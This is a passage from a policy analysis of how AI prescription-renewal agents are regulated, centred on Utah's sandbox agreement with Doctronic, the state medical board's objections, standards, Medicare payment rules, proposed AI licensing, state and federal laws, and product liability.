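American states decide who may prescribe. A licensing authority can suspend a doctor's licence, but it can't discipline a software company this way because the company has no medical licence. A state would usually enforce its law against unlicensed practice instead, but Utah has agreed not to do so for Doctronic's prescription renewals.

State pharmacy regulators have a more practical form of control, because a pharmacist must judge whether a prescription is valid before dispensing the drug. Doctronic's agreement covers renewals sent to pharmacists licensed in Utah, and it cannot oblige another state to accept a prescription that software authorised.

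State AI offices are newer. Utah's cannot grant regulatory relief alone, because the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For medical pilots, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. Each agreement covers one company and one product for up to 12 months. The office's current FAQ allows two one-year extensions, although Doctronic's signed agreement mentions only one.

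Other states are following. In June, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) counted four states that had enacted sandboxes for health care AI (Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah) and seven more with bills pending, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), conference slides from an organisation that certifies athletic trainers. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

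A review of public minutes from 63 medical and osteopathic boards, also in BOC's slides, found that only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023. The FSMB can advise these boards but cannot direct them. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June, an FSMB representative said the federation's guidance treats AI as a tool to assist a clinician, and that it had written none for AI acting autonomously.

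European law is more restrictive about software prescribing. EU medicines law defines a prescription as one issued by a qualified professional, and British regulations list the professions that may prescribe. The renewal agent could therefore hold a valid device certificate in the EU or Britain and still need a human prescriber. A sandbox run by a device regulator would not remove that requirement.

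### Writing technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary standards. These standards gain force when a regulator recognises them, a law gives companies credit for following them, or a hospital writes them into a contract. Regulators' forums and the World Health Organization (WHO) also publish guidance that governments can adopt.

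| Body | Publication most relevant to agents | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organisation manages its AI systems |
| American and British standards bodies | AAMI and BSI 34971 (2023) | How to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning |
| IMDRF | Good machine learning practice (January 2025) | Ten principles for developing AI devices |
| WHO | Guidance on large multimodal models (January 2024) | Ethics and governance of generative AI in health |
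| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | Standards to support the AI Act | Technical detail for the high-risk requirements |

The four dated publications apply to a clinical agent in general terms, but none sets an acceptable failure rate for prescribing. ISO/IEC 42001 could require the renewal agent's maker to have a process for finding and treating risks, and an auditor could confirm that the process exists. The company could pass this audit even if its agent missed one bleeding patient in ten, provided the company had followed its own procedures.

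The European standards could have more legal effect if the Commission cites them as harmonised standards, the status that ISO 14971 already has for devices. The people who draft them would then have considerable influence over what "human oversight" or "accuracy" means in practice. Large companies can afford to send experts to the drafting committees more easily than patients' groups can.

### Setting conditions of use

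A hospital can ban an agent, restrict it to certain drugs or require a pharmacist to check its orders. Its accreditor can influence those choices. The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. The two organisations recommend that a hospital:

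- put named people in charge of AI and train its staff
- protect patient data and tell patients when AI directly affects their care
- check each tool for risks and bias before use, and monitor it afterwards
- report AI safety events confidentially.

The guidance is voluntary and covers AI in general. If the Joint Commission made it a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have a strong reason to comply, because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, accepts accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the programme's conditions.

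Those conditions already limit agents on hospital wards by requiring staff to give drugs on the orders of a practitioner responsible for the patient's care. An agent could prepare an order, but a practitioner would have to take responsibility for it. Medicare's drug benefit pays for a pharmacy prescription only if it is valid under state law. Many people who take apixaban are on Medicare, so a state's decision about the renewal agent would also affect who pays for the drug.

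Payment rules can encourage the use of agents as well as restrict it. Medicare has had a billing code for autonomous retinal screening since 2021. In July 2026 it began a ten-year experiment called ACCESS, which pays organisations for results such as controlled blood pressure and lets them choose much of the technology. In a linked pilot, the FDA can decline to enforce some device requirements, including premarket authorisation, while manufacturers collect data on how their products perform. An agent could reach Medicare patients before a full device review, though the organisation using it would still have to follow state law on prescribing.

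In England, an NHS organisation must assess the clinical risks of any health software it deploys, with a suitably qualified clinician overseeing the work. This local assessment could reveal that a clinic's medication lists were too incomplete for the renewal agent, a problem that a national review might miss.

### The dispute between Utah's medical board and the state

In Utah, one part of the government permitted AI prescription renewals and another part objected. The state's AI office, its licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) made it public on 6 January 2026 and described the pilot as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

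On 20 April, 11 of the medical board's 14 members asked for the pilot's immediate suspension "pending further discussion". The signatories were eight doctors and three physician assistants. One doctor and the two public members did not sign. In their letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) gave these reasons:

- Every refill requires clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works.
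- The board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live.
- People with medical backgrounds should review every proposal before it starts.
- AI or "other financial motivations" must not override the duty to protect patients, which the signatories believed had happened here.

They did not oppose testing AI, and offered to help find safe ways to use it. They also did not identify any patient the agent had harmed.

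The licensing division and the AI office refused the next day. Their main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a physician still approved every renewal. The two directors added that the legislature had created the AI office in 2024 to run such trials, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and contributed many suggestions that were adopted. They denied any financial interest in the result and noted that the office could change or cancel the pilot.

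They also argued that the board could not order a suspension because it advises the licensing division and the Department of Commerce. They added that a letter of this kind should come only from a public meeting under Utah's open meetings law.

Doctronic's founders defended the pilot as safer than the existing system. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes their claim that 125,000 people die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. In a later interview with Fierce Healthcare, one founder attributed about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription, including the drug's cost. On the company's figures, easier renewals could prevent at most about 37,500 of those deaths, and probably far fewer.

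The state had the better argument about immediate danger, since suspending the pilot would have removed a service in which doctors were checking every decision. But the board was more persuasive on consultation. The AI office had consulted clinicians who reviewed the plan beforehand, while the state's own board of medical experts found out afterwards. Alan Smith, the board's chair, speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that members were in effect told "no, you don't have a say in it".

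The board answered the procedural objection at its next meeting, on 21 May. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show a unanimous vote to ratify the letter and enter it into the record. Two of the members who had not signed the letter explained at the meeting why they had not, but the minutes do not give their reasons. The board then voted for a joint meeting with the AI office.

At that meeting in June, the Utah Medical Association opposed using AI to replace care. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, observed that the discussion had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. Members were also unsure of their own role and asked whether the board had the authority to propose a working group.

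National organisations then joined the dispute. On 25 June, the American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independently validated evidence that they were safe, effective and fair. On 30 July, 11 groups, including Public Citizen (2026), asked the FSMB to urge state boards to oppose AI renewals until their legality and safety had been reviewed further.

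The board did gain influence. Its AI working group now meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before approval. The State of Utah had asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals. The state also clarified liability in Doctronic's terms and strengthened its requirements on health records and continuity of care.

But the board still has no veto, so the licensing division's director could approve a new pilot over its objection. In October the state approved three more pilots and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

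### The proposal to license AI

Among the state's slides for the board is a plan to license an AI system somewhat as Utah licenses physicians. It has three parts:

1. The FDA evaluates the system's "training", the equivalent of medical school.
2. The state monitors a "digital residency", in which the system works under supervision.
3. The licensing division continues to enforce professional standards afterwards.

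For the renewal agent, the FDA might examine the test conversations about bleeding, and Utah might then watch the agent handle 1,000 renewals with a clinician approving each. If the agent later began to miss cases of bleeding, the division could suspend its licence and stop it across the state within a day.

This is an idea for discussion, not Utah law. The slides list it as one of four "long-term regulatory hypotheses" for the board to help evaluate. The others are AI working in collaboration with a physician, a framework based on clinical trials, and oversight across the life of a model. The slides are undated but closely match the presentation that Zach Boyd, the AI office's director, gave at the June meeting. In late November the office's FAQ still stated that its agreements do not license companies to practise a regulated profession. The office can recommend legislation but cannot change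 a rule itself.

Bressman sees less difference between a pilot and a licence. He told the Associated Press that Utah had, in effect, already given a medical licence to something non-human. He is right that Doctronic's agreement lets software do a licensed person's work. But a licence would probably last longer than the present permission, which depends on a fixed-term contract, and it would give the state a standard to enforce.

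The plan divides the work sensibly, but it depends on the FDA evaluating agents for state licences, and there is no public sign that the agency has agreed to do so. Federal device law also bars states from adding certain safety requirements to those the FDA has set for a device, so a company could argue that a state's residency was an extra product test. Utah could reply that it was deciding who may prescribe, which is a state matter, and a court might have to settle the question.

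Utah would also need a rule on whether an agent kept its licence when its maker replaced the foundation model. Otherwise the company could put the agent through the residency with one model and then let it practise with a different one.

### State limits and the federal prescribing bill

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from Utah. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 allows therapists to use AI for administrative work but bars the software from making independent therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy. Hooper Lundy, a health care law firm, describes the act as among the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making. Nevada also restricted AI in mental health care that year.

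Other laws limit how clinicians and companies use AI without banning it. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to tell the patient they are using it and to review the records it creates. California bars AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence. The renewal agent could comply with both, but its advertising in California could not suggest that patients were consulting a doctor.

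Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to the Associated Press. A company could therefore need a licence in one state and a temporary waiver in another, and be prohibited from operating in a third.

The federal government has pressed states to regulate AI less. A presidential order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, though the order cannot by itself cancel them. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* suggests that the pilot frameworks in Utah and Texas may satisfy the task force's call for "minimally burdensome" oversight. A state that bans AI prescribing has more reason to expect a challenge, but states have long had the power to license the health professions.

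Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Healthy Technology Act, which would recognise an AI prescriber only if both a state statute and the FDA had authorised it. Doctronic would probably not qualify today. It has no known FDA authorisation, and Utah's statute allows temporary waivers but does not say that AI may prescribe. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

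This two-part test handles the division of authority well. An AI prescriber would need approval from both the FDA and a state, so a permissive state could not make up for a missing device review. Each state would still decide how much supervision to require.

### Liability through the courts

Courts set standards indirectly, by deciding who pays after an injury. If the woman who mentioned black stools bled after the agent renewed her apixaban, she might sue the clinic for careless supervision and the company for a defective product. In many states, she could support the product claim by showing that a reasonable, safer design was available. A fixed question about bleeding, with a rule that stopped the renewal if she said yes, would be strong evidence of such a design. The company's risk management file could help or hurt its case, depending on whether the company had considered this safeguard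 and why it was left out.

In most states, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn by warning the prescribing doctor, who is supposed to use that information for the patient. When an agent prescribes alone, no doctor receives the warning, so its maker would have more trouble using this defence. If a clinician approved a prescription renewal, both the maker and the clinic could blame the clinician.

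Utah has tried to ensure that an injured patient has someone to sue. A pilot company must carry malpractice cover for AI-related risks or insure itself, and it may not broadly disclaim liability in its terms. The AI office's agreement with Doctronic protects the doctors named on prescriptions from discipline for renewals they leave to the software, although the office describes licensing standards for the responsible clinicians as "untouched". The licensing division so gives up one way to make those doctors check the agent's work. The company must also cover claims against the state agencies that arise from its work under the agreement.

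A device's route through the FDA can affect patients' right to sue its maker. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device that had entered the market through the 510(k) process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval blocks most such claims. A Class III agent could therefore face stricter review before sale and fewer lawsuits afterwards. This arrangement is reasonable only if the review is good at finding dangerous faults.

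The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which should help patients injured by an agent whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct.

Lawsuits are a poor way to set the first standard for an agent. They begin after someone is hurt, take years and depend on the patient discovering that software was involved. They can still give companies a reason to fix dangers that a regulator did not think to test for.

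### Who should decide

The case for a national regulator is strongest for faults in the software itself. If an update makes the renewal agent overlook black stools, it will do so in every state, and a regulator with reports from all of them has the best chance of noticing. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argues that the FDA's existing powers are enough for generative AI (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Some of the FDA's own advisers want it to regulate only the product. At a 2024 meeting, the cardiologist Thomas Maddox argued that the FDA should approve a device for a use and then leave clinicians to use it as they see fit (Craven, 2024, *Generative AI*).

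That would leave a gap for the renewal agent. The FDA could test whether the agent detects bleeding, but could not decide whether software may sign the prescription. It also could not easily ensure that each clinic had someone to call patients whose renewals the agent refused.

State licensing could fill the first part of this gap. States already decide who may prescribe, and a pilot can produce evidence while federal policy is unsettled. Boyd told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators risk getting stuck because regulation moves slowly. But few states have the staff to examine a foundation model, and companies can choose where to start. Doctronic's founders said they picked Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". Their choice may reflect good supervision in Utah, but another company could look for the state with the least scrutiny.

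Utah's AI office also has a mandate to protect the public and foster innovation. Those aims are often compatible, since a dangerous pilot would damage confidence in later ones, but they can conflict when the evidence is uncertain and a company wants to move to the next phase. Giving the medical board a formal vote at that point would be a useful check, though it might let the medical profession block a competitor.

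Independent assessors could supply the technical skill that states and small clinics lack. CHAI has promoted a network of laboratories to test medical AI, and Utah now plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators. AdvaMed objects that such laboratories could duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand how a product is used. The objection about duplication is weak where the FDA has not reviewed the product, as appears to be the case with Doctronic. The concern that laboratories might not understand a product's use is a reason to have them test the finished agent with realistic records.

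Independence also depends on who chooses and pays the assessor. Europe's notified bodies earn fees from the manufacturers they assess. One of them certified the quality system of the French company PIP while PIP was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. For the renewal agent, the state could choose the assessor and charge the company for the assessment. A regulator would still have to act on the findings, because an assessor that found a 5% miss rate for bleeding could not order the company to stop.

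Local control puts deployment decisions closest to the patient. Peter Elkin, who chaired biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told the FDA's advisers that local governance probably matters more than national because values are often local. The American College of Radiology wants validation at each site and comparisons between sites, which could show that the renewal agent worked well in one clinic and badly in another with outdated medication lists. A large hospital could do this testing, but a three-doctor practice may be buying the agent because it is short of staff, and it would probably rely on the company's figures.

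Doctronic's service has no hospital or clinic between the company and the patient. The last independent professional to see a renewal is the pharmacist, who can refuse it or refer it to a doctor. But a pharmacist who sees only a valid-looking prescription for apixaban cannot know that the patient mentioned black stools.
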